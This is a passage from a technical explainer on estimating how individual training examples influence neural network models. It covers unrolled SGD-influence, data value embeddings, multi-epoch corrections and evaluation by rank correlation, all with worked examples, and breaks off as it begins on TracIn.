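# Estimating the influence of training examples by following gradients through non-convex training

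## What does it mean for a training example to influence a model?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Its basic question is how the finished model would differ if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Statisticians first asked this about linear regression, where one outlying point can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace the practice of deleting one case and refitting to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. Today people ask the same question of neural networks to debug a prediction, find mislabelled or deliberately poisoned data, or decide what a dataset is worth.

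The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example takes too much computation for a neural network, so researchers use gradients to estimate how a small change to the data would affect the result of training. Neural networks have non-convex losses, which complicate both the estimate and the question of what influence means.

### Loss, gradient and training step

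A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form one long vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a classifier that sees an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the usual choice is

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is zero when the model is certain of the right label and grows without limit as the probability of that label falls towards zero. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average of $\ell$ over all $n$ training examples.

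The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each of the $p$ parameters:

$$\nabla \ell(z;\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_p}\right).$$

It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many such steps, each computed on a small batch $B_t$ of training examples:

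$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales step $t$. Some definitions average over the batch instead of summing, which only rescales $\eta_t$. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ is the run's trajectory.

Nearly every method of estimating influence rests on the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a function by its tangent at one point:

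$$f(\theta + \delta) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta)^\top \delta.$$

The function $f(\theta) = \theta^2$ has slope 2 at $\theta = 1$. If $\theta$ increases by 0.1, the tangent line gives 1.2 and the actual value is 1.21, an error of 0.01. If $\theta$ increases by 1, the tangent line gives 3 and the actual value is 4, so a move ten times longer makes the error a hundred times larger.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, apply the approximation to a single SGD step on a training example $z$. Let the query $q$ be the test input whose loss one wants to explain. Then

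$$\ell(q;\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(q;\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t \, \nabla \ell(q;\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t).$$

If the loss gradients for $z$ and $q$ point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and a gradient step on $z$ also lowers the model's loss on $q$.

What the tangent leaves out is mostly curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives,

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_j \, \partial \theta_k},$$

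and the next term in the Taylor expansion of $L$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. Each eigenvalue of $H$ gives the curvature along one direction in parameter space. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss bends upwards that way, as across a valley; a negative one means that it bends downwards, as across the top of a ridge.

### Convex and non-convex losses

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Its Hessian then has no negative eigenvalues. If the curvature also stays above some positive amount in every direction (strong convexity), the loss has exactly one minimum, and training that runs long enough with suitable learning rates ends there regardless of where it starts or the order of the data. "The model without example $i$" is then well defined as the one minimum of the loss on the remaining data. Logistic regression with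 a penalty on large weights has a strongly convex loss. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, chose it for their controlled experiments because its unique optimum lets them compute reference answers accurately.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, even with only two parameters. Consider a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and that has to turn the input 1 into the output 1. Its squared-error loss is $(ab - 1)^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ is a minimum, so the minima form two curves, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. At $(1,1)$ the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss stays constant. The gradient is also zero at $(0,0)$, but the eigenvalues there are 2 and $-2$, so the origin is a saddle point with one direction of negative curvature.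 The loss rises if $a$ and $b$ move away from zero in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction.

Gradient descent with small steps goes from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1,1)$, from $(-0.5, -0.5)$ to $(-1,-1)$, and from $(2, 0.1)$ to roughly $(2.06, 0.49)$. Close to the saddle, a tiny change in the parameters determines which of the two curves the run ends on, and the gradient of a single training example can cause that change. The choice of curve matters little in this toy model because every minimum gives the same output. It matters more in large networks, where two runs can fit the training data equally well and still give different outputs for an input that neither has seen.

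Batch order matters for a similar reason. Each SGD step starts where the last one ended, so swapping two batches changes the gradient computed on each. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that this difference fades when a strongly convex loss is trained to convergence. It can persist when the loss is non-convex or training stops early. Both conditions often hold for large language models, many of which make a single pass over their data and never converge to a minimum.

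### Three counterfactuals

Write $\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without example $z_i$. The influence of $z_i$ on the query $q$ is

$$I(z_i, q) = \ell(q;\theta_{-i}) - \ell(q;\theta).$$

Suppose the query loss is 0.50 for the actual model and 0.53 for a model trained without $z_i$. The influence is $+0.03$, so the example helped. If the loss is lower without the example, the influence is negative and the example hurt. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this sign convention and the usual names, "proponents" for helpful examples and "opponents" for harmful ones. Other papers subtract in the opposite order or measure the effect of adding an example, so their scores need a sign change before comparison.

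The formula does not specify what "training without" means. Li and colleagues divide the definition of influence into the behaviour measured, the change made to the example, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. They found that altering any of these can change how the examples rank, even when every quantity is computed exactly. For neural networks, the training process causes the most confusion, and it comes in three versions.

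To measure the leave-one-out effect, we remove the example from the dataset and retrain from scratch, so that the example is missing from every epoch. If the second run uses the same starting parameters and the same batches, apart from the removed example, the result applies to one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this setting single-model data attribution.

The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is narrower. Here the run skips the example at one step $s$ only:

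$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s \sum_{z \in B_s \setminus \{z_i\}} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_s).$$

Every later step uses the original batches and learning rates but computes its gradients at the shifted parameters. Wang and colleagues credit this definition to Hara and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019 as "SGD-influence". An image used in ten epochs has ten such effects, and two identical copies of a document can have different effects if one appears early in training and the other late. In a single-epoch run, skipping the example at the only step that uses it is the same as removing it from the data, provided the rest of the run stays the same.

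The third target is the average effect over many runs with random starts and batch orders. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) study a quantity of this sort in *Datamodels*, and state that it describes the class of models a training procedure yields, not any specific model. Somebody deciding whether to include a data source in the next training run wants this average, as does somebody studying data poisoning, because an attacker who plants examples cannot know the victim's random seed. An investigator who asks why one deployed model gave one bad answer wants the effect in that model's own run, which can differ from the average because an example's influence varies between runs.

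### Example weights

Removal is all or nothing, and calculus needs something that can change by a little. The standard device is to give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its gradient wherever it appears:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

Setting every weight to 1 reproduces the actual run, and setting $w_i = 0$ removes example $i$. Intermediate values, such as $w_i = 0.6$, give models that have little use in themselves but form a continuous path between the two cases.

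Let $f(w)$ be the query loss at the end of a run with weights $w$, with the starting parameters and batch order held fixed. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of ones, and $e_i$ the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Influence is then a finite change in $f$, and a Taylor expansion around $w = \mathbf{1}$ predicts it:

$$I(z_i,q) = f(\mathbf{1} - e_i) - f(\mathbf{1}) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=\mathbf{1}}.$$

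The minus sign appears because the derivative is taken with respect to increasing the example's weight, and removing the example decreases it. The vector of all $n$ derivatives is the metagradient. For the trajectory-specific effect, the example has a separate weight at each step that uses it, and only one of those weights is set to zero.

Fitting a single number $\theta$ to data by least squares, which gives the mean, shows how accurate the first-order estimate can be. Let the data be 1, 2 and 6, so that $\theta = 3$, and let the query loss be $(\theta - 2)^2 = 1$. Without the 6, the mean is 1.5 and the loss is 0.25, so the true influence of the 6 is $-0.75$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of the 6 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing it is $-2$. This has the right sign but more than twice the true magnitude. Now suppose that the 6 is one of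 a hundred numbers whose mean is again 3. The estimate becomes $-0.0600$ and the true influence $-0.0597$. The weight goes from 1 to 0 in both cases, but with a hundred examples this moves the parameter far less, so the linear approximation is more accurate.

This problem is convex, and we can find its derivative in one line of algebra. For a neural network, $f$ includes the entire training run. Estimators differ mainly in how they compute or approximate $\partial f/\partial w_i$. Even an exact derivative describes $f$ only close to $w = \mathbf{1}$.

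### The cost of retraining

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of $n$ training examples requires $n + 1$ training runs. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With heavily optimised code, Ilyas and colleagues could train a small classifier on half of them in 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 50,001 runs would take almost ten days, and leave-one-out runs would take longer because they use almost the full set. Large language models have far more training examples, and few organisations can afford even one extra training run for them.

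Randomness in training increases the number of models needed to measure influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating a single example's average effect over seeds to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models. Halving $\sigma$ therefore takes four times as many models, and most single-example effects are small, so measuring them requires a small $\sigma$.

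Training on random subsets makes better use of the same computing time, since each run then provides information about every example. One can compare the average query loss of the models trained without an example with that of the models trained with it. Ilyas and colleagues instead fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's output from a list of which examples were in its training set, using 300,000 CIFAR-10 models trained on random halves of the data. They could train 40,000 models a day on a machine with eight A100s, so this took the equivalent of seven and a half days. Training on random subsets works well for small image classifiers but is impractical for models that take weeks to train.

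### How researchers grade an estimate

Retraining takes too much compute to be the estimation method, but it can be used occasionally to check the estimates. The most direct check is to retrain without each of a few dozen training examples, one at a time, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the true effects and the estimates. The correlation is 1 if both lists rank the examples in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and $-1$ if one order is the reverse of the other. But removing one example among many thousands usually changes the query loss very little, so the difference between seeds can easily be larger than the effect unless the retraining runs share their initialization and batch order with the original.

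Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on this idea. One draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the query loss. The estimator's prediction for each model is the sum of the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, averaged over queries. Park and colleagues report that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to measure it.

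In a made-up case, a model trained on six examples has a loss of 1.00 on a query. An estimator assigns an influence of $+0.30$ to A, $+0.10$ to B, $0$ to C, $-0.05$ to D, $-0.20$ to E and $+0.05$ to F. Five new models are each trained without two of the examples, and the predicted loss for each is 1.00 plus the influences of the two missing examples.

| Missing examples | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
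|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| C, D | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2 | 2 |
| A, E | 1.10 | 1.18 | 3 | 4 |
| B, F | 1.15 | 1.12 | 4 | 3 |
| A, B | 1.40 | 1.52 | 5 | 5 |

Two neighbours have changed places. With $m$ models, no ties and rank differences $d_j$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{5 \cdot 24} = 0.9.$$

Multiplying all six influences by ten leaves the LDS at 0.9, even though the last prediction becomes 5.00 against a true loss of 1.52, because the score depends only on the order of the predictions and not on their size. This matters in practice because Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two earlier estimators before they could plot them beside the true losses.

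An LDS also depends on how much of the training set is removed before retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom remove as little as 1%, while *Datamodels* removes half or more in some settings, so two scores are comparable only at the same fraction. Since each prediction is a sum of single-example scores, the LDS tests those scores only in groups. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the effects of examples add up, the LDS is approximately the correlation, across training examples, between the estimated influences and the true ones. When effects do not add up, a low LDS may result from summing the scores rather than from errors in the scores themselves.

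Many papers use tests that require less computation. The least demanding is to check whether the top-ranked examples resemble the query. Park and colleagues call this subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without either having much effect on how the model treats the other. A more popular test is detecting mislabelled examples. The experimenter corrupts a known share of the labels, ranks the training set by estimated harm, and counts how many corrupted examples come out near the top. The experimenter knows the right answers in advance and doesn't need to retrain the model.

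Detecting wrong labels is a limited test of an influence estimate, because a score can do well by separating wrong labels from right ones without predicting how much removing an example would change the query loss, or ranking the correctly labelled examples. The result is also very sensitive to choices that have little to do with the estimate's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with a fifth of the labels corrupted, and used 5,000 clean images as queries. They graded detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was 0.198 for a random one. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over saved checkpoints, scored 0.349 when the measured behaviour was the query loss and 0.602 when it was the network's raw output for the correct class. LiSSA, which corrects for curvature with an approximate inverse of the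 Hessian, fell from 0.535 to 0.421 with the same change. LiSSA was therefore the better detector when they measured the loss, and TracIn when they measured the raw output, but neither result establishes which estimator comes closer to the loss that retraining would produce.

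## How is one example's effect followed through a training run?

The most direct way to compute the derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$ is to apply the chain rule to every update of the run, which is called unrolled differentiation. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) used it in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to look for harmful training examples in neural networks, where older formulas fail because they assume a convex loss and a fully trained model.

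An example's SGD-influence originally meant the difference between the parameters of a training run and those of an otherwise identical run that skips the example whenever it comes up. The term now also refers to the first-order estimate of that difference, as in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026).

### The unrolled formula

Suppose the run uses each example once, and example $z$ appears at step $s$ in a batch of $B$ examples. Hara and colleagues average the gradients in a batch instead of summing them, so $\eta_t/B$ replaces $\eta_t$ in the SGD update.

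Let $\theta'_t$ be the parameters of the run without $z$, and let $\delta_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ be the displacement between the runs. It is zero until step $s$. There the second run leaves out one gradient (and still divides by $B$), which gives

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_s).$$

This is exact. The sign is positive because the original run moved against the gradient of $z$ and the second run did not.

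From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute the gradients at slightly different parameters. Let $H_t$ be the average Hessian of the batch at $\theta_t$. A small displacement changes the batch gradient by about $H_t\delta_t$, so

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t \delta_t = (\mathbf{I} - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Applying this at every remaining step gives the final displacement, and multiplying that by the query gradient gives the influence:

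$$I(z,q) \approx \nabla \ell(q;\theta_T)^\top (\mathbf{I} - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (\mathbf{I} - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\, \frac{\eta_s}{B}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_s).$$

What each factor $\mathbf{I} - \eta_t H_t$ does depends on the curvature. Along an eigenvector of $H_t$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, it multiplies the displacement by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$. Take a learning rate of 0.1. If $\lambda = 1$, the runs are in a valley whose sides push both of them towards the floor, and the factor is 0.9. Fifty such steps leave 0.5% of the displacement. If $\lambda = 0$, the factor is 1 and the displacement keeps its full size. If $\lambda = -1$, the runs are on a ridge, where each update drives them further apart. The factor is then 1.1, and fifty steps enlarge the displacement 117 times. (Positive curvature can also separate the runs if the learning rate is too large. When $\eta_t\lambda$ exceeds 2,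 the displacement changes sign at every step and grows.)

The order of the factors matters because the eigenvectors change as the parameters move. A displacement along a flat direction at one step may lie partly along a curved one at the next.

The derivation does not require the loss to be convex or the run to have converged. Each expansion is around parameters that the run visited, whatever the slope of the loss there, and the formula does not use the inverse of the Hessian, which would not exist if an eigenvalue were zero. The same formula, with fewer factors, applies to the model at any intermediate step. The loss does need second derivatives. Hara and colleagues tested a network with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so it meets this condition only away from the jumps. The formula is also not guaranteed to be accurate, because their bound on its error for non-convex losses grows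 very quickly with the length of the run.

The derivation also assumes that skipping $z$ leaves all later data unchanged. This is true of a fixed dataset, but *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that it fails when the learner affects later data. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so changing an update changes later attempts. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the unrolling to this case by adding a "sampling effect", the change in later data, to the change in later optimisation.

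### A run of three steps

A model with one parameter is simple enough to check the formula by hand. Let the loss of an example with value $a$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, which has gradient $\theta - a$ and Hessian 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and uses the examples $a = 1, 2, 3$ once each, in order, with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The parameter moves from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.29 and finally to 0.561. If the run skips $a = 1$, the parameter stays at 0 for the first step, then moves to 0.2 and finally to 0.480. Skipping the example changes the final parameter by $-0.081$.

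According to the formula, the skipped gradient is $0 - 1 = -1$, and each of the two later steps multiplies the displacement by $1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$:

$$0.1 \times 0.9^2 \times (-1) = -0.081.$$

The answer is exact for a quadratic loss because the Hessian is constant, so the linear expansion of the gradient has no error.

Let the query be another example with $a = 3$. Its gradient at the final parameter is $0.561 - 3 = -2.439$, which gives a first-order influence of $-2.439 \times -0.081 = 0.198$. The query loss rises from 2.974 to 3.175, so the true influence is 0.201. The 0.003 difference comes from the curvature of the query loss, which the last step of the formula leaves out.

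The influence is positive, so the example $a = 1$ helped with a query at 3, even though it pulls the parameter towards 1. This happened because the run began at 0 and stopped before the parameter reached 1. If training had converged, the parameter would have ended at 2, the mean of the data, or at 2.5 without $a = 1$. Since 2.5 is closer to 3, the example would have hurt.

### Forward and backward accumulation

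One can multiply out the formula from either end, and the choice determines how much computation and memory it takes. Forward accumulation starts with the displacement caused by skipping $z$ and carries it through the later steps. The result is a vector that gives the influence of $z$ on any query with one dot product. But each training example needs its own vector, with as many entries as the model has parameters, and each step requires multiplying every vector by the Hessian.

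Backward accumulation starts from the query gradient $u = \nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)$ and retraces the run. At step $t$ it computes a score for every example in the batch,

$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\, u^\top \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t),$$

and then replaces $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$ before moving to the step before. A single vector is now enough for all training examples. In the three-step run, one backward pass gives all three influences on the query at 3:

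| Example | $u$ on arrival | Gradient of example | Estimated influence | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 3$ | $-2.439$ | $-2.710$ | 0.661 | 0.698 |
| $a = 2$ | $-2.195$ | $-1.900$ | 0.417 | 0.432 |
| $a = 1$ | $-1.976$ | $-1.000$ | 0.198 | 0.201 |

Either order requires products of the form $Hu$. Computing $H$ first would be hopeless, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. Fortunately the product does not require the matrix:

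$$H u = \nabla_\theta \left( u^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta) \right),$$

with $u$ held constant. One takes the gradient of the loss, forms its dot product with $u$, which is a single number, and differentiates again. This Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the time that an ordinary gradient takes. The time for a backward pass is therefore of the same order as that for training, however many examples the dataset contains.

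The backward pass requires a lot of storage because it needs the parameters at every step. Hara and colleagues save them during training, along with the learning rates and the contents of the batches. Their largest experiment on CIFAR-10 trains on 40,000 images in batches of 64 for 20 epochs, which takes 12,500 steps. Storing 12,500 copies of a million-parameter network would take 50 gigabytes. Saving fewer copies and recomputing the steps between them reduces storage but takes more time. Forward accumulation can run alongside training and needs no stored trajectory, but for $n$ examples it needs $n$ vectors and $n$ Hessian-vector products per step.

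### How close the estimates came to retraining

Hara and colleagues first tested the estimator on problems small enough that they could rerun SGD without each training example in turn. They drew 200 training examples from each of three datasets: census records from Adult, posts about PC and Mac hardware from 20 Newsgroups, and images of handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, and a neural network with two layers of eight units. The query was the average loss on a validation set.

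They compared the order of the estimates with the true order by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For comparison they used the influence function of Koh and Liang, which relies on the inverse Hessian of the final model. In the neural networks this Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added 1.0 to its diagonal. The averages over 100 random draws of the data were:

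| Model | Dataset | SGD-influence | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 20 Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Neural network | Adult | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 20 Newsgroups | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | MNIST | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence had the higher average in every row, but its accuracy dropped sharply for the neural networks. A tau of 0.45 means that 72.5% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Hara and colleagues also compared the 20 examples with the most extreme true influences (ten at each end) with the 20 that the estimator picked. For the neural network on 20 Newsgroups, the Jaccard index (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined) averaged 0.25, which corresponds to about eight shared examples out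 of 20.

The test is also slightly easier than predicting the query loss. The "true" value in these comparisons is the query gradient times the true displacement of the parameters, so the test doesn't count any error from replacing the query loss with its tangent. In the three-step example, the estimate would get a perfect score on such a test.

The second experiment used convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Hara and colleagues removed the training images with the most harmful estimated influence on a validation set, retrained, and measured the error on separate test images, repeating this for 30 random splits of the data. After they removed 100 images, the error fell in 25 of the 30 MNIST runs and 26 of the 30 CIFAR-10 runs. The average improvement was statistically significant when they removed between 10 and 1,000 images from MNIST, or between 10 and 100 from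 CIFAR-10. Removing images at random gave no significant improvement, and neither did removing those selected by either of two outlier detectors. One detector tended to select images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which evidently did the models little harm.

Retracing only the last of the 20 epochs worked about as well and needs a twentieth of the storage. Hara and colleagues conclude that one epoch is enough in practice. However, their main comparison favours the one-epoch version, because they retrained with the images missing from the last epoch only, which is the change that this version estimates.

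### Data value embedding

A backward pass answers for one query, or one average over queries, and a new query means retracing the whole run. Wang and colleagues wanted to compute something for each training example once and reuse it for every later query. Their data value embedding is the final displacement that forward accumulation produces. They sum over the batch instead of averaging, so the $1/B$ disappears:

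$$E_s(z) = \eta_s\, (\mathbf{I} - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (\mathbf{I} - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_s).$$

The influence of example $z$ on any query $q$ is then $\nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top E_s(z)$. Replacing the Hessian with a simpler matrix avoids carrying a vector for every example through every step.

For a classifier that gives the correct label probability $f$, the loss is $-\log f$ and its Hessian has two parts:

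$$\nabla^2 \ell = \frac{1}{f^2}\, \nabla f\, \nabla f^\top - \frac{1}{f}\, \nabla^2 f.$$

The first part equals $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$, the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. Wang and colleagues drop the second part and use

$$H_t \approx \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)^\top.$$

Some researchers call this matrix a generalised Gauss–Newton approximation, a term for approximations to the Hessian that keep the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but ignore the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Others call this particular matrix the empirical Fisher.

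For a single example, the outer product of the gradient with itself can differ a good deal from the Hessian. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of the correct label, and the model gives that label probability $f$. The Hessian is then $f(1-f)$ and the outer product is $(1-f)^2$. At $f = 0.9$, the Hessian is 0.09 and the outer product is 0.01. At $f = 0.1$, the Hessian is still 0.09 but the outer product is 0.81. The two agree on average if labels occur as often as the model predicts, which is reasonable to hope for with a large batch and a well-calibrated model.

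With this matrix, multiplying a gradient by $H_t$ gives a weighted sum of the gradients in batch $t$. Carrying each of those gradients to the end of training gives that example's own embedding, so the embedding of an early example is a combination of later ones:

$$E_s(z^*) = \eta_s \nabla \ell(z^*;\theta_s) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{z \in B_t} \left( \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell(z^*;\theta_s) \right) E_t(z).$$

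At the last step the sum is empty, so the embedding is $\eta$ times the gradient. The computation then works backwards, keeping a running matrix $M = \sum E_t(z)\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^\top$ that holds everything the earlier steps need. The recurrence shows how later data reduces an early example's influence. Wang and colleagues describe a document on quantum computing whose influence fades if the run later uses many similar documents, but lasts if it remains one of the few on the topic.

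In a large network, $M$ would be as big as the Hessian, so Wang and colleagues compress each gradient with a random projection and treat the layers as independent. They record the gradients during training, when backpropagation already computes the parts needed to assemble them. For Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile text collection, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes. After training, they were computed at 668 examples per second on one A100. LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions, processed 42 per second because it has to recompute every example's gradient on the final model. The comparison assumes that the gradients were recorded during training. If only a few checkpoints are available, Wang and colleagues suggest treating each interval between checkpoints as one large step, which adds another approximation.

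They checked the embeddings' accuracy on a small network trained on a tenth of MNIST, retraining it without each of 100 images in turn. The measured effects correlated strongly with the embeddings and very weakly with influence functions, whether they removed the image from only the last epoch or from every epoch. This supports the recurrence and the Gauss–Newton substitution on a small scale. The test gives little evidence about the projection, which they switched off. In the last-epoch version, the horizon, the number of steps between using an example and measuring its effect, is also at most one epoch.

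### When in training an example matters most

Wang and colleagues had an embedding for every example in the Pythia run, so they could plot examples' average influence on the final validation loss against the step at which the model used them. They divided influence by the learning rate so that the learning rate schedule would not affect the curve. Influence is very high briefly at the start, then drops and stays low for a long time before rising gradually until the end of training.

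They explain the initial peak by the size of the gradients, which are large at first and shrink quickly. Early examples therefore move the parameters a long way, and the smaller gradients that follow undo little of that movement. Once gradient sizes settle down, the main effect is that training on similar data weakens an example's influence, and later examples have less of that training ahead of them.

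The method may account for some of the late climb. A sum of outer products has no negative eigenvalues, so with a suitably small learning rate, later steps cannot enlarge a displacement. If negative curvature amplified the effects of examples in the trough, these embeddings would not capture it. Wang and colleagues also use a formula for SGD to approximate Adam, which is the more usual optimiser for language models.

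An experiment that did not use the embeddings gives better evidence for the practical claim. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on batches chosen because their gradients were similar to those of validation data. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. Doing it only at the start, for less than 4% of the run, gave about half the full improvement.

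An average over batches can also hide abrupt changes in the influence of particular examples. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predict that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and confirm this in a toy model.

### Examples that appear in several epochs

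A document's position in the run can keep it from ranking as the most influential example for an exact copy of itself. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, for three epochs and used a copy of a training document about a military video game as the query. After one epoch, the most influential example was a different text, about the history of war. The original ranked first after the second epoch and again after the third.

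When a run uses an example repeatedly, Hara and colleagues apply the unrolled formula to each use and add up the results, and Wang and colleagues do the same with their embeddings. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, show that the sum drifts away from the true effect of removal. By the time the example comes up again, its earlier absence has already displaced the parameters. The gradient that the second run now omits is the one at the displaced parameters, and the sum uses the one at the original parameters instead. Their corrected recurrence, for a step that uses $z$, is

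$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \left( \mathbf{I} - \eta_t H_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B} \nabla^2 \ell(z;\theta_t) \right) \delta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t).$$

The additional Hessian term takes the curvature of $z$ out of the batch, since the run without $z$ never encounters it.

A second epoch of the three-step run shows the size of the correction. The full run now ends at 0.970, and the run that skips $a = 1$ both times ends at 0.869, a displacement of $-0.1012$. Computed separately, the effects of the two uses are $-0.0590$ and $-0.0356$, which add up to $-0.0946$, 6.5% too small in magnitude. In the corrected recurrence, the displacement of $-0.081$ from the first epoch passes through the second skipped step without shrinking and becomes $-0.081 - 0.0439 = -0.1249$. Two ordinary steps then multiply it by $0.9^2$, which gives $-0.1012$. The correction is as large as it can be here because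 the batch size is 1, whereas in a batch of 64 one example contributes a sixty-fourth of the average.

Adding up the uses gives the exact first-order effect of lowering the example's weight slightly in every epoch, with the sign reversed as before, though Shi and colleagues describe the theoretical basis for the sum as unclear. The sum is inaccurate for removal because removal lowers the weight all the way to zero, which makes higher-order terms matter. The corrected recurrence adds one of these terms.

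The correction requires a lot of computation. Each example has its own version of the matrix at the steps that use it, so a single backward pass no longer covers the whole dataset. Shi and colleagues carry one vector forward per example, which multiplies the number of Hessian-vector products by the size of the training set. To save time, they suggest restricting the calculation to the final layer or applying the correction at only some of the steps.

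Shi and colleagues tested their correction on the same three tasks as Hara and colleagues, with 400 training examples and 20 random seeds. For logistic regression on 20 Newsgroups, Kendall's tau between estimated and true loss changes rose from 0.91 to 0.97. For two-layer neural networks on clean data, it rose from 0.41 to 0.42 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.26 on 20 Newsgroups, and from 0.40 to 0.41 on MNIST, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.16. The benefit grows with the number of epochs, and Shi and colleagues report that in long runs the correction roughly halved the typical error of the neural-network estimates. In these short runs, however, the neural-network rankings barely improved, so most of the ranking error must come from elsewhere. Both estimators take every Hessian from the original run, but the run without the example passes through different parameters, where the curvature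 is also different.

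## What is lost when only gradient dot products are kept?

Unrolling a training run requires the parameters from every step and a Hessian-vector product at each one. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which needs only gradients and a few saved checkpoints. Its formula resembles the unrolled one without the Hessian factors, but it estimates the total drop in query loss over the steps that used an example. That total can differ a lot from what unrolling estimates, which is how the finished model would change if the example had been missing.

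### The drop in query loss at each step

Suppose that each training step uses one example. The query loss changes slightly at every step, and Pruthi and colleagues assign the whole change to the example used there. The idealised score of $z$ is the sum over its uses:

$$S(z,q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(q;\theta_t) - \ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\big].$$

A positive score means that the steps on $z$ lowered the query loss. Since every step belongs to exactly one example, the intermediate losses cancel when we add up the scores of the whole training set:

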